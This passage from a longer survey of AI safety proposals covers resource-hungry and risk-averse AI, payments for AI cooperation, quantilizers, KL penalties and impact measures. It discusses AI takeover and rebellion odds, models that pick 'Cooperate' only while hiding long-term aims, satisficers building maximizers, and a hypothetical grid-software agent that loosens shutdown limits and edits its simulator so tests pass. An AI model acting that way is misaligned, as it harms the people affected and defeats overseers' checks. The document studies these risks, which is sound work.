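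Their other two reasons apply even to a single simple goal. The AI may never be certain that it has succeeded, as with the pink car. It may also want to protect what it has achieved. An AI that wants a particular car to be red could build defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. One that wants something to last until the end of time could use a galaxy's worth of matter to build fortifications against aliens who might arrive in millions of years.

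This is a good argument against relying on a ceiling alone, but it shows only that such an AI would prefer to have the remaining resources if nothing else it cared about stood in the way. Some satiable preferences do stand in the way. For example, a wish never to break a promise is completely satisfied as long as the AI keeps its promises, but it can still rule out a plan that would break one, however much that plan would serve the insatiable preference. Adding up preferences as if they were separate, like air and charity, leaves out preferences about how to treat other people. The argument also doesn't establish how much an AI would risk to get more.

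Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that can be satisfied might need a whole solar system or galaxy, and might see people as competitors for those resources. It might also worry that people will build a rival superintelligence. Or it might need only a modest amount of resources but start by digging up Earth, because it is the nearest planet.

### What it would cost to leave people alone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a superintelligence with access to the stars would not spare the Earth just because it could easily do without it, since it can use both the Sun and the biosphere. If it is indifferent to people, it will strip the biosphere like the valley in the model he built with Benson-Tilsen. Even if it leaves the biosphere alone, everything on Earth will freeze once it encloses the Sun to capture its energy.

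The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that Soares should estimate the amounts. He guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The main drawback of keeping the planet livable would be a delay in industrial expansion, which he put at closer to a month than a year. He thought the energy in the biosphere was negligible by comparison, and that an advanced civilization could guard against human interference using less than a trillionth of its resources.

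Sparing humanity would take so little of an AI's resources that a very weak preference could decide whether it does so. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that most human societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they don't believe in. Suppose the pink-car machine holds a trillion units and gives up one of them for our benefit. Its chance of failure rises by 0.001/R × 10<sup>−12</sup>, which is 10<sup>−27</sup>. If it cared about human survival even slightly more than it cared about that added risk, that would be enough to save us. An equally weak dislike of people would be enough to kill us, and Christiano allowed for both.

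Soares replied that his post was about an AI that doesn't care at all, and that he had not tried to settle whether a real one would care slightly. In the post he says that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. In the comments he called it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he does not find that reassuring. People who decide to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and would end up preserving something quite different from the nature they started with. An AI might likewise keep only a version of us that it considered improved. The book's supplement compares us to chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many people care about them and hardly anyone wishes them harm, because people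 also want land and wood. Sparing us would take only a small share of an AI's resources, but the AI would still need some reason to give them up.

Christiano has the stronger argument about the resources needed to spare people. If sparing them takes a trillionth of an AI's resources, the AI would kill them for theirs only if its concern for them were almost exactly zero, and it is hard to be confident of that about a mind trained on human writing. Soares's point about the improved copy is harder to answer, because it concerns what the AI cares about, not how strongly. Christiano still gave roughly even odds that an AI takeover would kill billions, mostly for reasons unrelated to the long-run value of our atoms. AI systems at war with one another might need to move a few days faster than their rivals, and a weak system might carry out threats or kill people because it had no gentler way to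 stop them from interfering. In those cases, sparing people could greatly increase an AI's chance of losing a war.

### Refusing to gamble

A ceiling has another effect, which may be more useful than making the AI content. Suppose that x units of resources are worth

U(x) = 1 − 2^(−x)

Suppose an agent's utility has a ceiling of 1, and each unit it gets covers half the remaining distance to that ceiling. The first unit adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. Given a choice between 3 units for certain and an 80% chance of 1,000 units, the agent takes the 3 units, which have a utility of 0.875. The gamble has an expected utility of only about 0.8, because even 1,000 units are worth almost exactly 1. An agent whose utility equals the number of units would gamble, because the expected number is 800 units rather than 3.

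The cautious agent is still not satiable, since it would take 1,000 units over 3 if both were certain. But it is unwilling to risk a moderate amount for a chance at an enormous one. Economists call such an agent risk-averse and say that resources have diminishing marginal utility for it.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes that AI companies deliberately instil this attitude as a failsafe in case a system's goals turn out wrong. It recommends constant absolute risk aversion, and its running example is u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments. The curve has the same shape as the one above, and roughly every $69 covers half the remaining distance to the ceiling. "Constant" means that the agent makes the same choice about a given gamble however rich it is, so it doesn't take more risks as it gets richer.

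An AI like this can be bought off cheaply. Suppose that it gives a rebellion a 50% chance of winning it the universe and that failure would leave it with nothing. Suppose also that it is only 51% confident that people would honour an offer to pay it for cooperating. It prefers the offer of x dollars if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds once x reaches about $394. Spread over time, with the AI discounting future money at 10% a year, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI with linear utility and the same doubts would hold out for 98% of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying many times the minimum, partly as a margin for error and partly because AI systems might have moral claims to payment. A wage also solves the problem of the dry paint, because an AI that expects to be paid tomorrow always has something to lose.

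Designers don't want an AI to be as risk-averse as possible, because an extremely cautious AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, the theft has an expected utility of about 0.09 and cooperation about 0.5, so the AI prefers to cooperate. With a coefficient of 1, the values are 0.99 and 0.51, so it prefers to steal. Too little risk aversion only makes cooperation more expensive: with a coefficient 10,000 times smaller than 0.01, the price rises to about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for a superintelligent worker.

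The bargain depends on the AI thinking that payment is more likely than victory. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this won't hold for a system powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning. They hope to first pay less powerful systems to admit to hidden goals and do safety research that would help align their successors. People could promise a later bonus for research that nobody can evaluate yet. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an earlier proposal, would also delay compensation until checking whether an AI had cooperated required very few resources.

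A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the proposal warned that paying for confessions could backfire, just as paying workers to renounce a forbidden party might encourage them to join it. The reply was that the payment would come before any confession. In Thornley's version on the forum LessWrong, a tester gives the AI some money, promises that it will suffer no consequences, and instructs it to donate the money to a named charity. If the AI spends the money on something else, that reveals its goals.

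### Giving an AI what it wants when that is cheap

In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Alex Mallen's proposal starts from preferences that a system already has. Mallen compares unintended preferences to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but will drive almost anyone to lie or steal if they have no honest way to eat. If training has left an AI with a desire for high scores, for example, developers can easily give it a high score, and can even compute the resulting update to the model without ever deploying the updated version. Refusing would give the AI a reason to deceive them.

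His method is to find a reward S that the AI values as much as a 99% chance of getting the easily provided thing it wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome. The developers then give it S after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. An AI with no other unintended preferences should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep providing the reward. If that confidence is 90%, the threshold is about 89%.

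The argument about one leftover preference has some force here, and Mallen makes it himself. If 90% of an AI's unintended motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a wish for power, satisfying the 90% leaves the wish for power as the main unintended motive and may free the AI to pursue it, though the AI would still be wary of losing what developers give it. He therefore thinks developers should have fairly good evidence that the remaining motives are benign, which is harder to get than a list of the easily satisfied ones.

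Finding preferences that are inexpensive to satisfy is difficult too. Mallen tried a simplified version of the method on Claude Opus 4.6, offering it a choice between a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good answer to a history question, and a 90% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most. The model mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts it reluctantly took the donation, and in the other it declined to choose. The model may have had no such preferences, or it may have learned that admitting to them is discouraged. Even when the method works, a satisfied AI might put in less effort. Mallen thinks a little more training could restore its effort, but worries that the training might also teach it to want more than developers can provide at low cost.

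He thinks satisfying an AI's easily satisfied preferences is most promising for a system that mostly wants to help and is too weak to take over, but spoils its safety research by chasing high scores. He doesn't expect this approach to hold back an AI vastly more powerful than humanity.

### Whether training can make AI risk-averse

Developers can't give an AI practice at turning down a chance at vast resources, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that the habit carries over. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained it on choices with prizes of up to $100, then offered it prizes so large that the prompt had to explain them as multiples of everything $10 billion can buy today. Each question included a safer "Cooperate" option and a "Rebel" option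 with a lower chance of a much larger prize.

Before training, the model chose to cooperate in about 2% of the astronomical cases. Training on worked examples of cautious choices raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran raised it to 39%. The effects carried over to a striking degree across 98 orders of magnitude, but they are far from a failsafe, because the researchers report that even the best models still chose to rebel about a third of the time.

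Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing a character instead of drilling the answers. They wrote short first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and gave them, with the utility formula, to a frozen copy of the model. They then trained a second copy, which couldn't see the statements, to respond as the first would. The training used open-ended situations and excluded the multiple-choice gambles used in the test.

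The experiments used two Qwen models and two Gemma models. When the format changed, for example when words like "likely" replaced numerical probabilities or the model had to act through a software tool, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice in 90% and 95% of cases. The Qwen models trained directly on gambles did so in 46% to 57% of cases. Without a menu of options, models trained on gambles often gave the form of answer they had practised and staked the entire budget. This suggests that some of the apparent risk aversion in such models is a habit tied to the question's format. On the Gemma models, however, the older methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became so cautious that it refused every favourable gamble in one set of tests.

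All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate reward. If that carries over to money, deferred bonuses would be more expensive. The $394 payment, delayed by five years, would have to grow to about $633 at a discount rate of 10% a year, or about $3,000 at 50%. Both amounts are affordable, but this side effect was unintended, which is a reason to check for others.

In both experiments the models answered questions about imaginary money, so a model gave up nothing by picking "Cooperate", and a system with hidden long-term aims could pick it for that reason. Thornley and MacAskill answer that risk aversion is simple enough to train early, before a system understands its situation well enough to pretend. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to choose cautiously after a single pass over 32 examples. This suggests that caution can be trained quickly, but later training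 may also be able to remove a trait instilled with so few examples.

A reflective AI might not want to keep the trait, since preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks foolish. One familiar argument for abandoning it is that an unattractive gamble can become attractive when repeated. Many careful people would turn down a coin flip that wins $100 or loses $60, but a hundred such flips have an expected gain of $2,000 and less than a 1% chance of an overall loss. By similar reasoning, thousands of copies of an AI, each facing a separate gamble, might agree that they should all take their gambles.

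An agent with constant absolute risk aversion that refuses one coin flip will also refuse any number of independent repeats of it. The agent judges a gamble by the average of e^(−0.01X), where X is the amount won or lost, and refuses if the average is above 1. For one flip, the average is about 1.095. For two independent flips, the averages multiply to give about 1.2, and each further flip raises the result. These preferences also satisfy all four conditions that Bales examined, so no trader can exploit them in the usual ways. These results remove some reasons for abandoning constant absolute risk aversion, but they don't show that a trained network, which will only approximate the formula, would keep it.

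The proposal's critics worry more about how a cautious AI with bad goals would behave over time. One LessWrong commenter argued that it might accept deals, or do nothing, until a takeover was safe. He thought a reckless AI might be better for humanity in one respect, because a failed takeover attempt would alarm people more than a confession obtained in a laboratory. Thornley replied that such an AI would try only if it had a real chance of succeeding, probably above 1%, and that this is a large risk to run for the sake of evidence. Another commenter thought a strong enough AI would see a decisive takeover as the safest way to stop people from interfering with what it valued. The AI that defends its red car has the same motive, but a risk-averse AI that already earns a salary worth $800 has 99.97% of its maximum utility. If it trusts its employer completely, it will attempt a takeover only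 if its chance of success is above 99.97%.

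## Limits on how hard a system optimizes

The risk-averse agents in the previous section have scores that level off early, but they still search for the highest expected score as hard as any other maximizer, so they will tend to find any loophole in the score. A different remedy, which Arbital calls "mild optimization", keeps the goal the same but has the agent stop once it has done a reasonable job. The hard part is defining "a reasonable job" in a way that excludes extreme plans.

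### Satisficers

Herbert Simon introduced the satisficer, which accepts any option that passes a threshold, in the 1950s to describe how real creatures choose. The threshold isn't yet a complete rule, because several options may pass. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, complete it by having the agent pick among them at random:

P(a) = 1/N if EU(a) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

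Here t is the threshold and N is the number of options that reach it.

A designer could also complete the rule in other ways. The agent could take the first passing plan it finds, so its choice would depend on the order of its search. Or it could take the best passing plan, which would make it a maximizer with a threshold. The threshold is compatible with all of these rules, just as it was with the broomstick flooding the workshop.

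Picking at random helps only if harmless plans outnumber harmful ones among those that reach the threshold. Suppose twenty plans reach a threshold of 0.95 and one of them is disastrous. The satisficer then picks the disastrous plan 5% of the time. If the designer raises the threshold to 0.99 to get better results, the disastrous plan may be the only one that reaches it, and the satisficer will then pick it every time.

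Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a satisficer, which accepts any plan that scores high enough, may accept a plan to build a maximizer. A maximizer with the same goal would be very good at achieving it, so switching one on has a high expected score. If the satisficer can rewrite its own code, it could become the maximizer itself. In Arbital's terms, satisficing is consistent but not stable, because a satisficer can approve of remaining one but can just as readily approve of becoming something else. Limiting effort doesn't obviously help, because building an AI to do the work may take less effort than doing it directly.

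This argument shows that a satisficer might build a maximizer, but not that it would prefer to. If ten thousand simpler plans are also good enough, a random choice among them all will rarely pick the plan to build a maximizer. But to rely on this, the designer would have to know that there are that many simpler plans. Maximization can also enter less dramatically, because at many steps in an agent's reasoning, taking the top-ranked answer is as easy as taking a random good one.

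### Why milder rules can still favour power

The power-seeking theorem by Turner, Smith and colleagues, described earlier, assumes an agent that acts optimally. Turner and Tadepalli drop that assumption. In their simplest case, Pac-Man ends up dead, with a cherry, or with an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and a maximizer stays alive in the four where a fruit is worth 10.

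A satisficer with a threshold of 3 accepts anything worth 5 or 10. In two of the six cases death is worth 0, so the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit both meet the threshold, and it survives half the time. No assignment makes death more likely than survival. Averaged over all six cases, its chance of survival is (2 × 1 + 4 × 1/2)/6 = 2/3, the same as the maximizer's.

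Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. If the outcomes on one side contain n copies of those on the other, then at least n times as many reshufflings of the goal favour the larger side as favour the smaller one. This holds for satisficers, for agents that sample a few plans and take the best, and even for agents that try to get the worst score. The result depends on a property they call retargetability, which means that whenever one version of the goal sends the agent to the smaller set of outcomes, changing the goal can send it to the larger one.

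Pac-Man would also survive 2/3 of the time if he ignored the values and picked an outcome at random, so the theorem doesn't show that satisficers seek power. The tendency arises because there are two fruits and only one way to die. But the agent that picks at random is still competent, because it chooses a final outcome and then carries out whatever plan leads there. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. If an agent can reach most outcomes only by staying switched on, even a random choice of outcome will usually give it a reason to stay switched on.

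Competence therefore matters more than the strictness of the rule. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN explores so poorly that no reward of the kind Turner and Tadepalli consider gets it out of the first room. Go-Explore, which explores better, can probably reach many rooms, so changing the reward can send it to many different ones. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can redirect them in this way.

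The objections to the earlier theorem also apply to this one. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examines both, and its Dreamland example seems to apply to a satisficer as well as a maximizer. If there are enough ways of harmlessly counting sheep, a random choice among acceptable outcomes will usually be one of them. The theorem is still useful to a designer because it identifies a family of rules that won't remove the tendency to seek power. A rule outside that family has to consider something besides expected utility, such as whether a plan is the kind of thing a person would do.

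### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule of this kind, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It needs a base distribution γ, which gives every action a probability, for example the probability that a person would take it. It also needs a fraction q. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their probabilities under γ add up to q. Then it picks one of those at random, in proportion to γ:

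Q(a) = γ(a)/q for actions in the top fraction, and 0 for all others

If including the last action would raise the total probability above q, the quantilizer counts only part of that action's probability. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximizer limited to actions that have nonzero probability under the base.

The guarantee follows in one step. Let c(a) be the harm that an action does, where harm is never negative. No action is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base. Multiplying each action's probability by its harm and adding up gives

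Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

So the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent imitated the base (10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01). Nobody has to know what the harm is or write it into the score, because the inequality holds for every possible c. Taylor also showed that no rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected utility, because the quantilizer already gives the best actions all the probability that the guarantee allows.

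Suppose there are 1,000 policies, all equally likely under the base distribution, with scores from 1 to 1,000. Unknown to the designer, the top-scoring policy does 10,000 points of damage that the score doesn't include.

| Rule | Policies it might pick | Chance of catastrophe | Average score | Average after damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the base (q = 1) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 500.5 | 490.5 |
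| q = 0.5 | 500 | 0.2% | 750.5 | 730.5 |
| q = 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 950.5 | 850.5 |
| q = 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 995.5 | −4.5 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 100% | 1,000 | −9,000 |

Going from q = 1 to q = 0.1 nearly doubles the score and raises the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 45 points and raises the risk to 1 in 10. A satisficer with a suitable threshold could do equally well in this case, but its designer wouldn't know how many policies reach the threshold, and the catastrophic one might be the only one that does. A quantilizer's designer rules this out by fixing the share of policies the system chooses from.

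### Choosing q, and using it more than once

In the table, the best value of q is about 0.14, but calculating it requires knowing the size of the damage, which the designer doesn't know. If the damage were a million points, even imitating the base would lose about 500 points on average. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests setting the fraction according to one's tolerance for risk. That is reasonable, but it requires some idea of how risky the base is.

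Choosing q is much harder for difficult tasks. Suppose that one plan in a billion from a human base would cure a disease. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer finds such a plan about once in a hundred million attempts. With q at one in a billion, it would find one every time, but the guarantee would then allow expected harm up to a billion times the base's. This seems the most serious limitation of quantilizers, since people want very capable AI partly for things that humans almost never manage. Users can also in effect lower q without noticing. Someone who reruns a 0.1-quantilizer until he gets a result that only 1% of its outputs achieve gets no better guarantee than he would with q = 0.001.

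Risk also accumulates with repeated use. If each use of the 0.1-quantilizer in the table carries an independent 1% risk, a hundred uses carry a 63% risk of at least one catastrophe, compared with about 10% for the base. That ratio is still below ten, but it can grow far beyond ten when the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose that ten particular bank transfers in a row would empty a company's account, and that an ordinary employee would make each one with probability 1/20. The base produces the whole sequence about once in 10 trillion attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each transfer separately with q = 0.1 could make each one with probability 1/2, and so produce the whole sequence about once in a thousand attempts.

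The designer could avoid this by applying the rule once to complete ten-step plans, which keeps the ratio at ten, but the number of possible plans grows enormously. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to problems with many steps (MDPs model sequences of decisions in a changing situation). It gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially, so computing the policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. However, it assumes that the costs at different steps are independent, so it does not cover the example of the drained account.

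### The quality of the base

The guarantee is relative to the base, so a bad enough base makes it worthless. If 1% of human trading plans involve fraud, and fraud pays well, a 0.1-quantilizer that scores plans by profit may commit fraud 10% of the time. If 10% of the plans involve fraud, it may commit fraud every time without breaking the guarantee.

A base can also look safe on average only because its harms and benefits cancel out. Suppose the score leaves out 100 points of benefit in half of all ordinary plans and 100 points of harm in the other half. Imitating people then has an average hidden effect of zero. But if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half and causes 100 points of hidden harm every time.

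*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares the guarantees that quantilizing, imitation and plain maximization give. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the score can miss any amount of harm but only a limited amount of benefit. If the score can miss any amount of benefit, imitation gives the best guarantee when missed harm is also unlimited, and the best choice is either imitation or plain maximization when missed harm is limited.

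Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. A car had to escape from between two hills but earned points for being far to the right, so a maximizing agent kept it on the right-hand hill. A hopping robot had to travel forward but earned points for leaning forward, so the maximizer made it fall on its face. A pinball player could earn a high score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want, and the maximizer did this. Carey built quantilizers by training networks to imitate only the top-scoring human demonstrations. They did better than the maximizers on all three tasks, judged by what the designer actually wanted.

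The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. Pinball was the only one of the three tasks with a theoretical guarantee. Carey notes that the guarantee doesn't strictly cover a trained network, because the network only approximates the true quantilizer and learns from a sample of the base. These 2019 results from small tasks support the claim that quantilizing can be safer than maximizing a bad score, but they don't show that it reliably improves on copying people.

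Quantilizers seem to have an advantage over satisficers when it comes to creating successors. Handing the job to a maximizer may be an excellent way to reach a threshold, but if people almost never do it, a quantilizer will rarely do it either. Arbital explains this by imagining an adversary who can make some outcomes terrible, as long as doing nothing special remains tolerable on average. Because the adversary could ruin any one unusual outcome, an agent facing it would spread its choices over many good outcomes, as a quantilizer does. But the protection depends on delegation being rare in the base distribution. Engineers often set up optimizing programs, so a base distribution drawn from their work might include many plans for building a maximizer.

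### Staying close to the starting model

The training of language models already uses a relative of the quantilizer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, notes that developers often penalize a model during reinforcement learning for moving away from its pretrained version. The training then looks for the distribution of outputs P that maximizes

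λ × (expected reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

Here P₀ is the starting model and λ is the weight on the reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) × log(P(a)/P₀(a)), which is 0 when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The best solution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(λ × reward), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1.

In the example with 1,000 policies, λ = 0.01 gives the catastrophic policy a probability of about 1%, the same as the 0.1-quantilizer. If an error in the reward gives that policy 1,500 points instead of 1,000, its probability rises to about 60%, and at 2,000 points it is over 99%. The quantilizer's probability of choosing it stays at 1%, because the quantilizer uses only the ranking and the policy was already at the top.

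The penalty therefore works poorly when a reward can be wildly wrong about rare outputs. It limits the average departure from the starting model, whereas a quantilizer limits the departure for every action. Carey similarly points out that methods using a weighted sum of reward and imitation can incur unlimited losses when the reward is wrong. Capping the reward helps because it limits how much more likely any output can become, as a quantilizer does, though this limit can be very loose. If rewards run from 0 to 1,000 and λ is 0.01, no output can become more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as before.

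A developer can also stop training early, before the model learns to exploit the reward's flaws. Both methods depend on the starting model being reasonably safe and give up some of what further training could achieve.

### How much a safe objective would have to contain

Marklund and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this kind of restraint. In their model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes but can give the agent only a proxy, which is fixed in advance and scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The agent then learns how the world works and picks the policy that maximizes the proxy.

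They compare the result with what two ignorant agents would achieve. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, so it is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over. They call the best result such an agent can achieve the contemporary value, because it represents the designer's situation before any AI acts. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective. Its result is far worse, since it would rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels.

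Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information about the designer's preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D is another Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the safety threshold and roughly what an agent with a random objective would achieve. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

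Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, one in a million is safe, and the agent must reach a safe one at least half the time. D is then about 9 bits. If the agent can attain only one outcome in a thousand, the proxy must contain at least 9,000 bits. Any safe outcome the designer names will probably be out of reach, so she must also specify which others would be acceptable.

For a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software, an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and test results. Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. They imagine the agent being rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. In this scenario, it loosens the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still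 pass.

The sabotaged simulator is a plausible failure, but the estimate of terabytes is less convincing, because describing one future in full is different from picking out some safe future. With one safe outcome in a million and an attainability of one in a billion, the bound is about 9 billion bits, or a little over a gigabyte. Companies train language models on much more text. Each safe outcome would need a terabyte only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. They might be if we count every possible string of records, since nearly all of those are gibberish.

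The theorem's strongest assumption is that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so knowing that one blackout is bad is no help in judging the next. People's preferences aren't like that, since nobody needs to reject each gibberish future separately. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes in the same group have the same value. They argue that the required information stays enormous if the world is deterministic and all the outcomes in a group are attainable under exactly the same conditions.

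That further condition seems doubtful. "The lights stay on" covers a vast number of detailed futures, and a capable agent could nearly always bring about one of them, even if it could rarely bring about a particular one. With groups like that, p is close to 1 and the enormous multiplier disappears. The theorem also assumes that what the designer values is independent of what the agent can attain. It describes precisely one way that competence could turn a flawed objective into a disaster, but it doesn't establish that real objectives meet its conditions.

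Another result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, assumes only that the best ignorant policies could differ in how well they turn out. However little information the proxy contains, there is then some proxy and some value of λ for which an agent held close to those policies does better than the contemporary value. The table of 1,000 policies shows the same pattern, with moderate selection improving the result and too much ruining it. The theorem doesn't show where the turning point is, or whether the improvement is large enough to matter. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want as it works, which their model of a fixed objective doesn't cover.

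### Aiming at a target

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have designed aspiration-based agents, which try to make an expected result equal a target or fall within a target range, instead of maximizing it or getting it above a threshold. A satisficer that needs at least five litres of milk is free to bring home a tanker, but an agent that aims for an average of five is not.

If the agent predicts the world correctly, it can hit any target between the lowest and highest averages that its policies can produce. It takes one option that falls short and one that overshoots, and mixes them at random. If the small shop always has three litres and the large shop always has six, it goes to the large shop with probability

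(5 − 3)/(6 − 3) = 2/3

When a task has several steps, the agent sets a new target after each one, chosen so that the average target across all possible outcomes still equals the original target.

Setting a target probability removes the main pressure behind the pink-car problem. An agent that aims for a 95% chance of a pink car has no reason to gather vast amounts of spare paint, because raising the chance to 99.9% would miss the target. But if the easiest plan succeeds 99.9% of the time, the agent has to make itself less reliable on purpose. Widening the target to everything above 95% would prevent that, but it would also turn the agent back into a satisficer.

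An agent that aims only for an average can also produce extreme outcomes. A heating system with an expected temperature target of 68 degrees could choose 28 or 108 with equal probability. Heitzig and colleagues therefore have the agent mix less extreme options and use further criteria to choose among the many policies that meet the target. Their approach also needs a hand-written decision rule, separate from the agent's learned model of the world, and a language model trained as a single network has no such rule.

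Turner and Tadepalli's theorem is a reason to think that much of the safety has to come from these further criteria. It covers every rule that depends only on expected utilities, including one that picks whichever plan comes closest to a target. An aspiration leaves the agent free to choose a safe plan but doesn't identify which plans are safe. Heitzig and colleagues suggest judging plans by how predictably the agent behaves and how much it changes its surroundings, which requires a way to measure that change.

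## Limits on side effects

An impact measure penalizes an agent for how far its actions change the world, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. This is appealing because the designer doesn't have to list everything people care about. In Fantasia, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water but doesn't tell it to keep the floor dry. An impact measure would still penalize the broom for flooding the workshop, because a flood is a large change. A penalty on resource use covers only what an agent uses up, while an impact measure should also cover what the agent breaks or takes control of.

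Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the idea its general form:

U = u − μ × R

Here u is the score for the task, R measures the impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. u has a ceiling but R does not, so a large enough impact outweighs any success at the task. An AI that filters spam could do its job perfectly by shutting down the internet, but the penalty would far exceed the gain.

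Defining R is hard because every action changes everything a little. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI then predicts how likely each combination of values w is with and without its own activity:

R = max over w of |P(w | AI on) − P(w | AI off)|

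Only predictable changes count toward an AI's impact. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then swings a close election, its impact is low because it couldn't have foreseen the result. Taking over the world would disturb many of the quantities used to measure impact at once.

This formula can miss a large change. If a trillion combinations are equally likely without the AI, and a different trillion are equally likely with it, no single probability changes by more than one in a trillion. Adding up the differences would detect the change, and Armstrong and Levinstein offer taking the maximum difference as only one option.

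The physical size of a change is a poor guide to how much it matters. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) recounts Armstrong's argument about an AI whose actions nudge the Earth very slightly, so that the planets' orbits shift noticeably over a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would be trivial by comparison. A useful measure therefore needs some information about what people value, but not a full account. Naiff and Goel point out that Gandhi and Hitler, despite their different values, would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act.

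### Compared with what?

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested different baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves one square at a time. They scored desired behaviour as 1 and undesired behaviour as 0.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk past. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An agent with either of the two penalties described below, measured against the starting state, scored 0 because it took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, and neither penalty distinguished the customer's actions from the agent's.

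Comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted avoids this interference but leads to offsetting. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so saving it counts as an impact for as long as the vase stays intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent saved the vase, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 here. Under the same penalty, a person who prevented a death would have an incentive to see it happen later. Some offsetting is welcome, though. In an example from Naiff and Goel, a robot that opens the door to fetch groceries should close it again.

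The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has saved the vase, the baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent has nothing to offset. But an action such as putting a vase on a conveyor belt may have effects that appear only later, so the comparison has to include what would happen after each choice. Krakovna and colleagues found that this baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour, but they also describe a case where it fails. When the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the car is wrecked in the baseline anyway.

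### Relative reachability

A designer could measure impact by asking whether the agent can still return to the baseline. The trouble is that any irreversible act gets the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase may as well break a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many situations the agent can no longer reach:

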